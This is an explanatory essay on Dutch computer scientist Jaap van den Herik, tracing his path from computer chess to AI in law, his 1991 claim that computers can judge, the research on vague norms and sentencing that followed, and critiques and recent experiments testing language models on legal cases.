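# Jaap van den Herik on computers as judges and the future of machine intelligence

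## Who is Jaap van den Herik, and why did a computer chess researcher turn to law?

Jaap van den Herik (born 1947) is a Dutch computer scientist who worked first on computer chess and then, for more than thirty years, on artificial intelligence (AI) in law. He held chairs in computer science at Maastricht and Tilburg and, from 1988 to 2021, a chair in law and computing at Leiden. On 21 June 1991 he gave his inaugural lecture there, titled *Kunnen computers rechtspreken?* (Can computers judge?). His answer was yes, and two national newspapers put the story on their front pages the next day, as van den Herik (2021) recalled in his Leiden farewell address, *De kracht van de blinde vlek* (The Power of the Blind Spot). Judging here means deciding a legal case with authority and giving reasons for the decision, as a court does, rather than predicting what a court will decide.

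By 1991, Van den Herik had already told professional chess players that a computer would overtake the best of them, and hardly any had believed him.

### From chess player to chess researcher

He chose to study mathematics partly because of chess. He told Beuving (2016), in *Het keerpunt van Jaap van den Herik*, that chemistry would have tied him to laboratory hours, whereas he could do mathematics at any time of day, and that Amsterdam was the centre of Dutch chess. He took a year off to play full time and won the Dutch student championship in 1968. At the world student championship in Austria, he then lost his first three games, finished with 4.5 points out of 10, and concluded that he was a good player but not a top one.

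After his degree he moved to Delft University of Technology, where he spent half his time teaching analysis and linear algebra and the other half setting up research in computing. A former student, Barend Swets, wanted to enter a program in the European computer chess championship and needed a machine to run it on. Delft asked Van den Herik to supervise. He decided to concentrate on endgames, when few pieces are left, because programs played them very badly. A computer of the time could not even force mate with a king and queen against a lone king.

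One way to fix this is to calculate every position in advance, a procedure Van den Herik explains in *Rubrum*, a short article from 1991. A program lists every possible position with a given set of pieces and marks the ones that are checkmate. It then works backwards to all positions one move from mate, then two moves, then three, until it finds no new positions. Each position now has a number, its distance from the goal, and the computer plays the ending perfectly by always moving to a position with a better number. His example is rook and bishop against two knights, which Lewis Stiller had just computed on a supercomputer. This ending has more than six billion positions, and the stronger side needs up to 223 moves to force a winning simplification.

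Such a list gives the best move in every position but no reason for it, except that it is the quickest. Grandmasters want to understand an ending through concepts such as pins and forks, and Van den Herik challenged chess programmers to find such concepts in the data.

His doctoral project, which he began in 1978, covered much more than endgames. In his 2016 farewell address at Tilburg, *Intuition is programmable*, Van den Herik admitted that he had wanted to write almost three dissertations: one on computer science and AI, one on rules of thumb and the psychology of thinking, and one on the philosophical foundations. He had a supervisor for each. H.J.M. Lombaers knew about computers, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had written the standard study of how chess players think, and S.J. Doorman was an analytic philosopher. The finished dissertation, *Computerschaak, schaakwereld en kunstmatige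 intelligentie* (Computer Chess, Chess World and Artificial Intelligence, 1983), ran to 630 pages.

In the technical part of his thesis, he told Rijcken in *Interview with Jaap van den Herik, Founding Father of the BNVKI*, he worked on minimizing the chess knowledge a program needs, on sorting it, and on equivalence classes, which are groups of positions that a program can treat alike. He also asked what would happen to chess once a program beat the world champion. He discussed this with many people, including the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and Herbert Simon, Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, and the world champions Mikhail Botvinnik, Max Euwe and Anatoly Karpov. In 2021 he called the thesis the first on AI in the Netherlands. "One of the first", as he put it to Rijcken, is safer, since Denis de Champeaux de Laboulaye had completed a dissertation on algorithms in AI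 in 1981.

### The forecast and Deep Blue

Van den Herik later complained that the response came mainly from people who had read only the predictions. In 2021 he said the central one was that a computer program would outplay the human world champion before 2000. But he told Rijcken he had predicted only that it would happen "one day". The dated version would earn him more credit, because the deadline made it possible to prove him wrong, but it comes from his own account 38 years later.

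In either version, almost no one agreed with him, and Van den Herik told Beuving that people declared him mad. Around 1980 he had interviewed ten grandmasters about the future of computer chess, and he reports that only one, Genna Sosonko, expected the machine to beat human players. Several of the others could imagine a program rated 2500 or 2550 (Van den Herik himself was rated 2290) but nothing higher, and they did not explain why progress should stop there. De Groot disagreed with the forecast because he thought that play at the top takes intuition and that nobody can program intuition. Euwe did not believe the forecast either.

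The history of computer chess gave the sceptics some support. In 1957 Simon predicted a computer world champion within ten years. Ten years later, the field's best program, Mac Hack, scored half a point from five games in a local American tournament and earned a rating of 1243. Van den Herik's history of the subject, *Computerschaak* (2018), also describes how the Dutch grandmaster Hein Donner dismissed chess computers in a newspaper as expensive junk. Donner played Belle, then the computer world champion, at Delft on 5 March 1982. He won in 56 moves and compared the machine's play to that of his four-year-old niece. Van den Herik still thought the trend was set.

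The test came with Deep Blue, which IBM built for the purpose. It lost a first match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2 in 1996. In the second match, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second, and the score was level before the sixth and last. Kasparov played the opening of that game too provocatively and lost, which gave Deep Blue the match by 3½–2½ on 11 May 1997. Kasparov maintained that a human grandmaster must have helped with one of the machine's moves, and IBM never let Deep Blue play again.

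The forecast came true more than two years before its deadline, though by a margin of one game. If "outplay" means consistent superiority, the date is a little later. The program Fritz drew an eight-game match with the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2002, and Kasparov drew with Deep Junior in 2003. Deep Fritz did not beat Kramnik until 2006, when it won 4–2. Van den Herik himself, talking to Rijcken, took that match as the end of human superiority in chess. He was right on the main point, whether it would happen at all, and nearly all the experts he had asked were wrong.

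The way chess programs succeeded changed his idea of AI. Until his doctorate he used Simon's definition, that an AI program should mimic human thinking. But the strongest chess programs came to depend on searching enormous numbers of positions, and as early as 1991 he wrote that technology was pushing the "intelligent method" aside. He moved to defining an AI program as one that gives insight into human thinking, and since about 2000 he has defined AI as the ability to deal adequately with issues in the real world. Under this last definition a machine need not reach its results as a person would, which makes it much easier to imagine one as a judge.

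### A chair in the law faculty

He turned to law long before Deep Blue. According to *Expanded BioGraphy*, a career summary from 2024, he was a visiting professor at McGill University in Montreal in 1984 and worked in Leiden's computer science department from 1984 to 1988. In 1987, Maastricht made him professor of computer science, and Leiden's law faculty invited him to introduce it to modern computing.

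The faculty hardly knew what it wanted. According to van den Herik, the word "computer" was coming up for the first time on its board, led by the dean, the political scientist Alfred van Staden, and the board was unsure what a computer was or whether lawyers needed one. Van Staden persuaded the Leiden University Fund to endow a chair in legal informatics, and the Queen gave the consent that such a chair still required. Van den Herik thinks he was lucky to have already written a dissertation on AI when the selectors were looking for someone. He started on 1 June 1988, working one day a week alongside his post in Maastricht.

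He was already thinking about the question that became his lecture, whether computers can judge. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing had asked whether machines can think, and Van den Herik had spent ten years on a narrower version, whether computers can play chess. He says the step from chess to judging was small, but he also knew it was audacious and kept the idea to himself.

The step from chess to law may not have been small. Chess has fixed rules, complete information and an undisputed result, while a legal case may lack all three, and no match can establish whether a machine is better than a judge. A chess program can also choose moves without giving reasons, as the endgame lists do, but a court has to explain its decisions. In November 1988, when the chairman of the university's executive board raised the matter of his inaugural lecture, Van den Herik answered that he knew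 chess thoroughly but not yet law, and that he would need three years instead of the usual one. They settled on 21 June 1991, eight years to the day after he had defended his thesis.

He used the time to read like a first-year law student. He was looking for a legal counterpart to De Groot's study of the chess player's thinking, but found surprisingly few books on how judges think, though there were plenty on the philosophy of law. He was not the first in the Netherlands to raise his question. His reading included a 1986 article by Corien Prins whose title translates as "The computer in the judge's seat", and a 1987 article by Jaap Hage called "Themis as robot", after the Greek goddess of justice. Prins and Hage were by then his colleagues at Leiden.

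He kept the Leiden chair for 33 years. From September 2008 to January 2016 he was also a professor in Tilburg's humanities faculty, and in 2014 Leiden extended his post to its science faculty. By his farewell on 8 October 2021, he had supervised 90 doctorates, 25 of them on law and AI.

### Rules, vague words and old cases

When he arrived, most work on AI and law involved building knowledge systems, also called expert systems, which are programs that apply rules and facts taken from human experts to a case. Dutch researchers had several by 1990, including TESSEC, which dealt with the law on social assistance. In a program of this kind, the user enters details of an applicant's household, income and savings. The program then applies a chain of if-then rules and reports whether the person qualifies and which rules it used. This suits lawyers because the rules also explain the result.

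JURIX, the foundation for legal knowledge systems in the Netherlands and Belgium, came out of this line of work. Kees de Vey Mestdagh proposed it to Van den Herik in 1989, and Van den Herik became its first chairman, barely a year into his law chair. Few people then had experience in both AI and law. Van den Herik had also been one of the 19 founders of the Dutch AI association in 1981.

Rules are hard to write where the law is deliberately loose. A vague norm is a legal standard whose words do not settle how it applies, and Van den Herik's stock example is "suitable work" in Dutch unemployment law. Suppose an engineer who has lost her job is offered warehouse work at two thirds of her old pay, an hour's travel away. Whether that work is suitable depends on the pay, the level of the work and the distance, but the statute does not fix how much each of them weighs. A programmer who wants a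 rule has to get it from somewhere else, most obviously from earlier court decisions.

Case-based reasoning uses those earlier decisions directly. The program finds past cases that resemble the new one and adapts their outcomes instead of applying a general rule. Sentencing is a natural example. Van den Herik cites two almost identical prosecutions, which J.C.M. Leijten described in 1989, that had completely different outcomes. In both, a driver's gross negligence had killed two children. A judge who could search the sentences in comparable cases could at least have seen that a proposed sentence was out of line with them. The method depends on what counts as similar, so someone has to choose which features to compare.

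With machine learning, the computer makes part of that choice. The program receives many past examples with their outcomes and calculates how much weight each feature should have. Board games were an early testing ground here too. Arthur Samuel's 1959 work on checkers was about a program that learned the weights it used to evaluate a position. In criminal justice, the standard use is to estimate the risk that an offender will reoffend, based on the records of earlier offenders and whether they reoffended. Van den Herik considers this a relatively simple task for such models. The output is a probability, and a judge must still decide what the sentence should be. A program trained on past rulings learns what courts have tended to decide, and from a record like Leijten's two cases it would also learn the courts' inconsistency.

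## What did he argue in 1991, and what did the research that followed show?

A program that applies welfare rules does only part of a judge's work. Van den Herik and his Leiden colleagues had tried to spell out the rest before he gave his lecture. *Onderzoek op het gebied van de rechtsinformatica te Leiden*, a description of the group's research programme that he wrote with Schmidt, Hage and other colleagues, sets out what a lawyer must know to decide a case. The lawyer must know the legal sources, such as statutes and earlier rulings, and how to use them, and must also be able to describe what happened in legal terms. They saw finding the law and fitting it to the facts as a single process, because nobody can do one without the other.

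The hard part is evaluation, the Leiden group's term for weighing considerations, some of which may be moral or economic, and making a choice. Every decision finally rests on it. A computer needs an explicit procedure for this, but hardly anyone had made explicit how lawyers do it. The builder of a knowledge system therefore had to choose between general statements of law, which were safe but of little use to someone with an actual case, and more specific ones, which were probably wrong. For the time being, the group proposed to leave much of the evaluation to the user, who should be a lawyer, and to build systems that would not give an arbitrary answer when their knowledge ran out.

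This was a large concession, because deciding whether a warehouse job is "suitable" for an unemployed engineer is almost entirely a matter of evaluation, and a system that leaves that decision to its user is not judging.

### Why he still answered yes

His yes was about what computers would eventually be able to do. According to Schmidt's *Ought Computers Adjudicate?* (2007), Van den Herik ended the lecture by saying he expected computers to judge better than human judges one day. He thought it might take centuries, and tentatively mentioned the year 2984, but he was willing to take any bet that it would happen. He then asked whether people should let computers judge once they can.

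Van den Herik acknowledged obstacles in his lecture. Verheij (2007), in the fictional dialogue *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Van den Herik Test*, lists four of them: vague norms, open texture, interpretation and maintenance. Open texture affects even words that look precise. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, or a working army truck that serves as a war memorial. Maintenance is a problem because the law keeps changing. When a high court abandons its earlier line, someone has to work out which of the old rulings in a system are no longer useful.

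All four make a machine judge difficult to build, and Van den Herik treated them as problems to solve. He had met a similar objection in chess, De Groot's claim that nobody can program intuition. At his doctoral defence in 1983, Van den Herik replied that intuition rests on knowledge stored in the unconscious, and that AI's task is to make that knowledge explicit. A judge's sense of what is reasonable might be made explicit in the same way. But the programs that later beat the grandmasters relied on search, and nobody had written down what grandmasters know, so the programs' success does not show that legal evaluation can be made explicit.

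Van den Herik's preparatory reading included Nieuwenhuis's *Legitimatie en heuristiek van het rechterlijk oordeel* (1976), which separates finding the arguments for a decision from justifying it. The Dutch constitution requires a judgment to contain its grounds, and those grounds have to satisfy other lawyers. On this view, a machine could reach its decision very differently from a human and still be judging, provided that its reasons withstood scrutiny.

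### The reception

The main hall was full, and people in two more rooms followed the lecture by video link. Wim van der Poel, one of the founders of Dutch computer science, called the title a great find. The professors in their benches were less sure. After the applause, Ferry Feldbrugge asked his neighbour, Peter Kooijmans, whom they had appointed, and Kooijmans assured him it would be fine. The next morning, *De Telegraaf* gave the story three quarters of its front page and *de Volkskrant* a quarter. That June, the trade paper *Computerworld Nederland* published an article called *Rechtsprekende computers* (1991), with a subtitle that translates as "Big Brother or the better judge".

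According to Schmidt, who worked with Van den Herik at Leiden, people objected to his audacity in raising the question among Dutch legal academics at all, and did not fiercely contest his arguments. If so, the uproar is weak evidence of whether Van den Herik was right. He suspects that not all of his team believed in the idea at the time, though they found it exciting.

### Three months of flawless advice

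The lecture closed with a proposition that Verheij later named the Van den Herik test. In Verheij's wording, if a computer gives "flawless legal advice for three months", then "the machine is the judge, no matter what either thinks of that". "Either" presumably means the human judge and the machine. Schmidt translates the same sentence with "adjudication advice" instead of "legal advice", and writes that the computer becomes the judge, not that it is the judge. Both men were close to Van den Herik. Verheij had done his doctorate under him, and both pieces appeared in a book for his sixtieth birthday.

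Verheij presents the test as an analogy with Turing's, in which a machine passes if an interrogator exchanging typed messages with it and a person cannot reliably tell which is which. Both tests assess only the machine's output, not how it was produced. But Turing's test requires the machine to resemble a human, while Van den Herik's requires it to make no mistakes, so a perfect imitation of a human judge, mistakes included, would fail. The American law professor Eugene Volokh later proposed a test closer to Turing's. Under his proposal, described in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), people should accept a computer judge if a human panel rates its written opinions as at least as good as a human judge's.

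Van den Herik's version leaves open who decides whether the advice was flawless, a problem Volokh's version avoids. Any competent lawyer can check the advice in a routine case, but where good lawyers disagree, there may be no agreed answer to check it against. Three months is also an odd way to set the length of the test, because the number of cases matters more than the time. A system that errs once in a hundred cases has about a 60% chance of getting through fifty cases without a mistake, but only about a 5% chance of getting through three hundred. Three months might also pass without a change in the law or a really new question.

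Passing would therefore be strong evidence that a machine gives good advice on the kind of case it has seen, but it would not give the machine any authority. Judges get their authority from legal appointment, and Schmidt points out that Dutch law implicitly requires them to be human, since a candidate must produce a certificate of good conduct. He reads Van den Herik's sentence as a prediction about how institutions will behave, and doubts it. People still hold their own chess tournaments even though computers play excellent chess.

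The sentence is quite plausible on a more modest reading. If a judge always follows the computer's advice, the computer is in effect deciding the case. In maintenance and damages cases, Dutch judges already receive a calculated amount, which they may depart from if they explain why. The columnist Jaspers, in *Rechtspraak liever kunstmatige intelligentie dan het willekeurige maatwerk van menselijke rechters*, would not be surprised if they hardly ever depart from it. Somebody could test this guess by comparing the calculated amounts with the judgments.

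Schmidt devotes most of his essay to whether computers should judge once they consistently do it better than people. He considers several objections and finds none compelling. One is that current law requires human judges, to which he replies that laws change. Another is that nobody can measure freedom and security on one scale. He answers that he has assumed the computers perform better, so they must have got round this problem somehow. That assumption removes much of what people worry about, which makes his conclusion less impressive than it sounds. His final proposal, which does not depend on future machines, is that computers should now judge cases whose outcomes are already predictable.

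### From a question to a statement and back

In his 1991 lecture, Van den Herik asked whether computers can judge. In *Computers kunnen rechtspreken* (1999), he stated that they can. According to Verheij's *A Second Coffeehouse Conversation on the Van den Herik Test* (2021), the 1999 chapter also added empathy and the creation of law to his list of obstacles.

Courts create law when existing rules don't cover a case. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that electricity could be stolen, although the criminal code covered only the theft of tangible objects. A computer that had learned the code and the earlier cases would presumably have acquitted the defendant. Schmidt thinks little would have been lost, because parliament would then have had to change the law itself, which is more democratic. Verheij's dialogue argues instead that nobody can predict a landmark ruling, so it is unfair to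 demand that of a machine, which should be assessed on whether it could decide such a case acceptably. Schmidt considers empathy secondary to good reasons, since a badly reasoned judgment is of no use to the parties, however kindly delivered. The lawyer in Verheij's dialogue still doubts that he would like a machine to judge him, even if it had passed the test.

Van den Herik and Franken (2002) restored the question mark in their title, *Rechtsprekende computers?*. Hans Franken, the Leiden professor of information technology law, did not share his co-author's view. In a lecture that Van den Herik attended, Franken (2019) recalled their many public debates on the subject. He accepted that computers can help a judge gather data, compare cases, check the consistency of the reasoning and explain decisions better, but said that was all they could do.

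### De Wildt: 98 out of 104

The lecture also served as a research programme, and Franken contributed to that too, suggesting that they start from jurimetrics, the use of measurement in the study of law. Their first doctoral student, Jaap de Wildt, studied the vague concept of "suitable work" and defended his dissertation, *Rechters en vage normen* (Judges and Vague Norms), on 22 June 1993. He asked whether one can describe a court's decision on a vague concept as a function of the features of the case. If so, the program can do at least some of the evaluation that the Leiden group had wanted to leave to the user.

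De Wildt analysed 104 decisions of the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest Dutch court for social security. He built detailed models for pay level and for the nature and level of the work on offer, and a smaller one for geography. He found seven significant factors. The resulting knowledge system matched the court's decision in 98 cases (94%), which Van den Herik calls a particularly satisfactory result for a first study.

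Van den Herik bases the 94% figure on 98 matches among the same 104 decisions from which De Wildt derived the model, and mentions no separate test cases. As reported, the figure measures how well seven factors summarise rulings that the court had already made. The score would probably be lower on new cases, because a model fitted to 104 decisions also picks up some patterns that occur in them by chance.

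How impressive De Wildt's 94% is also depends on how often the court ruled each way, which Van den Herik does not report. Verheij's second dialogue gives an example from the European Court of Human Rights. In February 2021, someone who predicted a violation in every case, without reading any of them, would have been right in 18 out of 23, or 78%. An AI system that had been in the news for predicting the court's decisions got 14 right, or 61%. If the Dutch court had found the work suitable in nine cases out of ten, 94% would be a small improvement on predicting "suitable" every time. If it had ruled each way equally often, 94% would be a considerable achievement.

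Even so, a handful of factors reproduced nearly all of a court's decisions on one vague norm, which is notable because lawyers often speak of such norms as if each case were unique. De Wildt's system departed from the court six times, so it is still a long way from passing the 1991 test, which allows no errors.

### Quast: would it work for another norm?

A model of "suitable work" is of limited use if every other vague norm needs its own. In her 1996 dissertation, *Computers en vage normen* (Computers and Vague Norms), Jeanette Quast asked whether one can describe the application of one vague norm so that the description also works for others. Her program, LEIDRAAD, had six modules: initiation, instruction, selection of the points in dispute, reasoning, explanation and follow-up.

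The modules are named after the stages of a case. The unemployed engineer's case would go roughly as follows. The initiation module opens the case, and the instruction module collects the facts ("instruction" is a Dutch legal term for preparing a case). The next module identifies what is in dispute, perhaps the pay and the travelling time but not the level of the work. The reasoning module weighs the reasons for and against calling the job suitable, the explanation module sets out why one side prevailed, and the follow-up module deals with what has to happen next.

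The reasoning module is the interesting one because it weighs reasons, and the Leiden group had said it could not yet make weighing explicit. Hage and Verheij (1999), in *Rechtsinformatica*, a survey of the field, explain that in such systems a satisfied rule provides only one reason for a conclusion. There may be reasons against it, and the conclusion follows only if the reasons in favour outweigh them. They report that LEIDRAAD could do this for simple cases.

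Van den Herik says that LEIDRAAD became a generic model, and he, Quast and her co-supervisor Leo Aarts presented it as one at the JURIX conference of 1996. But he names no second norm on which Quast tried it and gives no rate of agreement with a court. The procedure could plausibly carry over to other norms, since any dispute has facts, contested points and reasons on both sides, but the factors and their weights could not. For "reasonable notice" or "good faith", someone would have to go through the rulings on that norm, as De Wildt had done for the original one. Reusing the procedure would save programming work, but most of the legal work would remain. Van den Herik nevertheless calls Quast's dissertation an unrecognised breakthrough. It came second in a Leiden competition for the best dissertation in its field, in a year when the jury awarded no first prize.

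Legal knowledge systems succeeded commercially where the rules were more exact. Marnix Weusten, whom Van den Herik co-supervised at Utrecht, developed a method that any lawyer could follow to build such systems. The publisher Kluwer used it for two products, one on dividing pensions after a divorce and one on property transfer tax.

### Oskamp: equal sentences

Eduard Oskamp approached the problem through cases. The research centre of the Ministry of Justice wanted to know why courts punished essentially equal crimes so unequally, partly because of the two fatal driving cases that Leijten had described. From 1993 it funded a project on information technology and sentencing. By then Van den Herik had concluded that neither rules nor rules of thumb were enough here and that the work had to become more empirical.

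In his 1998 dissertation, Oskamp responded with a sentencing database to support judges rather than replace them. He organised it around the general cycle of case-based reasoning, in which the system proposes an outcome, the user can correct it, and the system stores the new decision for next time. Van den Herik thinks the diagram of this cycle gives a deep insight into how a judging machine would think, and later researchers in Leiden adopted it.

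A judge cannot learn from such a database whether the usual sentence is right. If courts have been too lenient with dangerous drivers for twenty years, the database will recommend leniency, and every new sentence that follows the recommendation will strengthen the pattern. Van den Herik gave this warning in *Artificial Intelligence in het Recht* (2018), a note from eLaw, his centre in Leiden, to the justice committee of the Dutch parliament. He wrote that a system that takes its standard from past cases will apply it repeatedly, and can thereby confirm the unequal treatment of men and women. In America, he thought, the result could be racism.

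### Hamburg: two rulings on euthanasia

Fred Hamburg, who came from outside the university, wanted to use the same cycle for a far more sensitive subject, euthanasia for adults. He asked Van den Herik whether a knowledge system could in principle hold all the considerations about quality of life that arise in such decisions. Van den Herik hesitated and consulted friends before he agreed. The university had to waive its limit of two supervisors so that Heleen Dupuis and the psychologist and AI researcher Eric Postma could join him.

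Hamburg wanted to show that existing practice was inconsistent, and he tested this on two Supreme Court decisions. In the Chabot case of 1994, a psychiatrist had helped a physically healthy woman to die who was in great mental distress after the deaths of her two sons. The court accepted that suffering without a physical cause could in principle justify such help, but it convicted the psychiatrist because no independent colleague had examined the woman. In the Brongersma case of 2002, a doctor had helped an 86-year-old former senator to die who was not seriously ill but was tired of life. The court required the suffering to come mainly from a recognised medical condition, physical or mental. Hamburg concluded in his 2005 dissertation that the two rulings essentially contradict each other.

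The two rulings contradict each other if the feature that matters is how badly the person suffers. A defender of the court could reply that the cases differ in a relevant way, because the woman in the Chabot case had a psychiatric condition and the senator had none. Whether there is a contradiction therefore depends on the choice of which features to compare. A computer model is useful because its builder has to write that choice down, although the model cannot show that the choice is correct.

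Hamburg then proposed an important role for computer decisions in this area. Van den Herik thought the big question was how far society would accept that. At a public symposium the day before the defence, in November 2005, he and the other supervisors put the question to a bishop, the parliamentary leader of a Christian party and an ethicist. He remembers the discussion as respectful.

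## Could a computer take a judge's place, and when?

When Beuving asked Van den Herik in September 2016 whether a computer can judge, he replied that computers already do. He said that in maintenance cases and naturalisation requests, the judge follows the computer's decision. A month later, the Dutch lawyers' magazine *Mr.* published his article "In 2030 computers will judge" (title translated from Dutch). But in 2021 he estimated that machine judges were about eighty years away.

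| When he said it | What computers would do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, Leiden lecture | Judge better than human judges | Perhaps centuries; tentatively 2984 |
| September 2016, to Beuving | Decide maintenance cases and naturalisation requests | Already |
| October 2016, in *Mr.* | Judge | 2030 |
| March 2018, in the eLaw note to parliament | Evaluate ethical decisions | Possibly 2068 |
| 2021, to Rijcken | Do simple and complex legal tasks at least as well as people | "The foreseeable future" |
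| 2021, to Rijcken | Serve as judges | About 2100 |

### 2030 or 2100?

Henry Prakken, who works on AI and law at Groningen and Utrecht, used the 2030 date as an example of hype. In *Is the Robot Judge Near?* (2020), a translation of a 2018 article, he quotes it as Van den Herik's claim. But a footnote in Bex and Prakken's *De Juridische Voorspelindustrie* (The Legal Prediction Industry) shows that the quoted words are the title of a magazine article, and editors often write those titles. The 2021 interview is a better guide to Van den Herik's views because he explains there what the dates refer to.

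His eighty-year forecast is mainly about the human measure, his term for taking individual circumstances into account within the legal framework. He told Rijcken that computers would manage this within that time. He expected them to match people at legal tasks sooner, but gave no date. He said he could not predict whether they will replace judges, since society and government decide that. So a program might write sound decisions in dismissal cases decades before he would call it a judge, and even then a country might refuse to appoint it.

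This removes some of the conflict between the dates. But if the 2030 claim was about routine cases, it is odd that he had told Beuving a month earlier that computers were already deciding some of them. If it was about judging in general, he moved the date by about seventy years within five years and did not tell Rijcken why.

He was more cautious in front of judges. At a workshop in September 2017, summarised in de Rechtspraak's *Rechter van de toekomst* (2017), he said that the balance between human and computer intelligence was shifting. Computers, unlike judges, could not work with vague norms such as reasonableness, though he was sure they would get a long way even with interpretation. Van den Herik evidently did not think that De Wildt's work on "suitable work", by then 24 years old, had settled the matter. According to Leiden University's *Jaap van den Herik in Universiteit van Vlaanderen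 podcast on computers*, he said in a 2020 podcast that computers can give good judgments by searching through decisions in comparable cases, but that they still need vigilant human oversight.

### Predicting a decision and making one

Prakken's main objection, which applies whatever the date, is that predicting a decision is different from making one. Newspapers had reported that an algorithm could predict the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, and some concluded that computers would soon replace judges. In Prakken's view, this conclusion confuses the two tasks. The algorithm counted how often certain words occurred in a judgment and related those counts to the outcomes of earlier cases. It contained no legal knowledge and could not give a legal reason for its answer.

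It was also a poor predictor. Like the system in Verheij's example, it did worse than always guessing "violation", which would have been right in 84% of cases of this kind. The algorithm needed a large part of the judgment it was supposed to predict, including some of the court's own arguments. A later system used only the facts and the history of the case. Bex and Prakken report that it was right 75% of the time, while always guessing "violation" would have scored 76%. Its accuracy fell to between 58% and 68% when its makers trained it only on cases older than the ones it had to predict, as real forecasting requires. One of the phrases that counted most towards a violation was "the first applicant".

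Better technology could improve these scores, but it would not answer the objection. Bex and Prakken give an example, with invented numbers added here. Suppose a judge sends defendants to prison unless they would lose their jobs, in which case they get a suspended sentence. The judge sees 100 defendants from the Schilderswijk, a poor district of The Hague, and 100 from Wassenaar, a rich town nearby. In the first group 80 are unemployed, and in the second 10. The judge therefore sends the 90 unemployed defendants to prison.

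A program that is given only the addresses will find a strong pattern. If it predicts prison for everyone from the Schilderswijk and a suspended sentence for everyone from Wassenaar, it is right in 80 cases from the first group and 90 from the second, or 85% overall. That is quite a good forecast, but if the program passed the sentences, 20 people with jobs would go to prison because of where they live, and 10 unemployed people from Wassenaar would stay out for the same reason. Even the 170 defendants who got the "right" sentence could object that it should not have been based on their address.

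Computers have already outperformed doctors at recognising skin cancer, but Bex and Prakken deny that this shows they will outperform judges next. A laboratory can examine the cells under a microscope, so the doctor's and the computer's diagnoses can both be checked against the same independent fact. A program that predicts rulings can be checked only against the judge's decision. If the judge makes a mistake and the program predicts it, the prediction counts as a success, so its results can never show that it judges better than the judge.

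This objection applies to Van den Herik's 2020 remark about searching comparable cases if the computer merely copies the usual outcome. It applies less to De Wildt's model, because the model's factors matter in law and could be given as reasons. American researchers had similar results with trade secret disputes, where programs using factors such as a signed confidentiality agreement predicted 82% to 88% of outcomes. But someone had to read every case and mark the factors by hand, which is already part of a judge's work.

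In 2018, Prakken thought full automation was possible only where a computer could establish the facts itself and nobody had to interpret them, as with some speeding fines. He considered even an ordinary complaint about internet fraud too hard, because the program would have to recognise from the victim's account that the seller had used the "cunning tricks" that the law requires for fraud. This part of his argument is now out of date, because language models can read such an account and explain in legal terms whether it describes a trick.

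### Language models decide two cases

A model might base its decision on something irrelevant and then write a respectable legal justification, so a fluent explanation does not prove that the legal reasons produced the decision. One way to test this is to change an irrelevant detail and see whether the decision changes too.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago did this in *Judge AI* (2025). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. In the four versions of the case, the defendant came across as either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. The judges were influenced by sympathy and hardly by precedent, while GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran could not get it to behave more like the judges by rewording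 its instructions.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary problem, a car accident in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. In an earlier experiment, 61 federal judges had decided the same case, and 52% of them had reached the legally correct result. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time. Some other models did no better than the judges.

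These results are much better than those of the prediction studies, because the models worked from the legal materials and were measured against a standard other than a judge's decision. GPT-5 did the equivalent of ignoring the address in the Hague example. But each experiment used variants of a single case, with the facts neatly set out in advance. A perfect score on one problem shows that a model solves that problem reliably, not that it could give three months of flawless advice on whatever comes in. The judges also had limited time, and no one's case depended on their answers.

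It is also unclear why the 48% of judges who missed the correct result did so. They may have got the law wrong, or some may have thought the correct rule led to an unfair result and looked for a way round it, which some lawyers regard as part of the job. A model that always applies the rule treats people equally, but somebody still has to notice when the rule leads to a bad result.

### What the human measure requires

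The human measure became a political phrase in the Netherlands after the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority demanded ruinous repayments from thousands of parents, often over small errors. By Van den Herik's definition, officials and judges must use whatever room the law leaves for a person's circumstances, but they may not ignore the law out of pity.

Rijcken objected that there is no fixed list of such circumstances, so a computer cannot learn them all. Van den Herik answered that people cannot either, and he assumed that a good approximation would be enough. For a problem unlike anything in its training data, a program would look for analogies and measure how far the new case is from the old ones.

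This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection from a machine and not from a judge, but it is less helpful to someone with an unusual problem. Suppose the unemployed engineer refuses the warehouse job because she has to be near a father with dementia. A judge who has never had such a case can still see that her reason might matter. A system with seven fixed factors cannot take it into account. Van den Herik conceded to Rijcken that the first systems would lose information because they would depend on features chosen in advance, but he trusted researchers to solve this problem. Language models have partly solved it, since the engineer can now tell her story in her own words. The two Chicago experiments did not test whether a model would give her father's situation the right weight, because the sympathetic details in them were legally irrelevant.

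Van den Herik had a weaker answer on bias, which he had warned parliament about in 2018. When Rijcken asked how to keep machines from inheriting it forever, he called this a vital question that deserved enough energy and money. He was asking for research, which does not answer the objection.

He came closer to an answer in a 2022 podcast, where he pointed out that courts already have to take local differences into account. For instance, more pickpockets work at Schiphol Airport than in Groningen. If researchers made such differences explicit, a computer could handle them too, according to the summary in Leiden University's *Leiden Law Cast*. Explicit criteria help against bias because people can inspect them and argue about them. A court might defend a heavier sentence for theft at an airport as a deterrent, but nobody could defend one for living in the Schilderswijk. A program that learns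 from past sentences would treat both as correlations between place and sentence, so a person has to specify which one is a legitimate reason for a heavier sentence.

### Less and less human control

The lawyer in Verheij's 2021 dialogue no longer doubts that AI works, and finds it "actually rather scary". She fears a society with ever more computer autonomy and "ever less human control". Her friend Alex replies that robots have not conquered the world yet.

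Alex gives a serious answer later, arguing that AI should become more like law, with systems that construct possible answers and test them in critical discussion, under permanent checks and balances. He expects AI systems to become "much more human-aligned" before any passes the Van den Herik test. By the end the lawyer says she is no longer scared. Verheij has her reassured rather easily, since Alex has described how AI ought to develop but given her no reason to think that companies and courts will develop it that way. A system that argues well also wouldn't necessarily leave people in control, because a busy judge will check its arguments less often as they get better.

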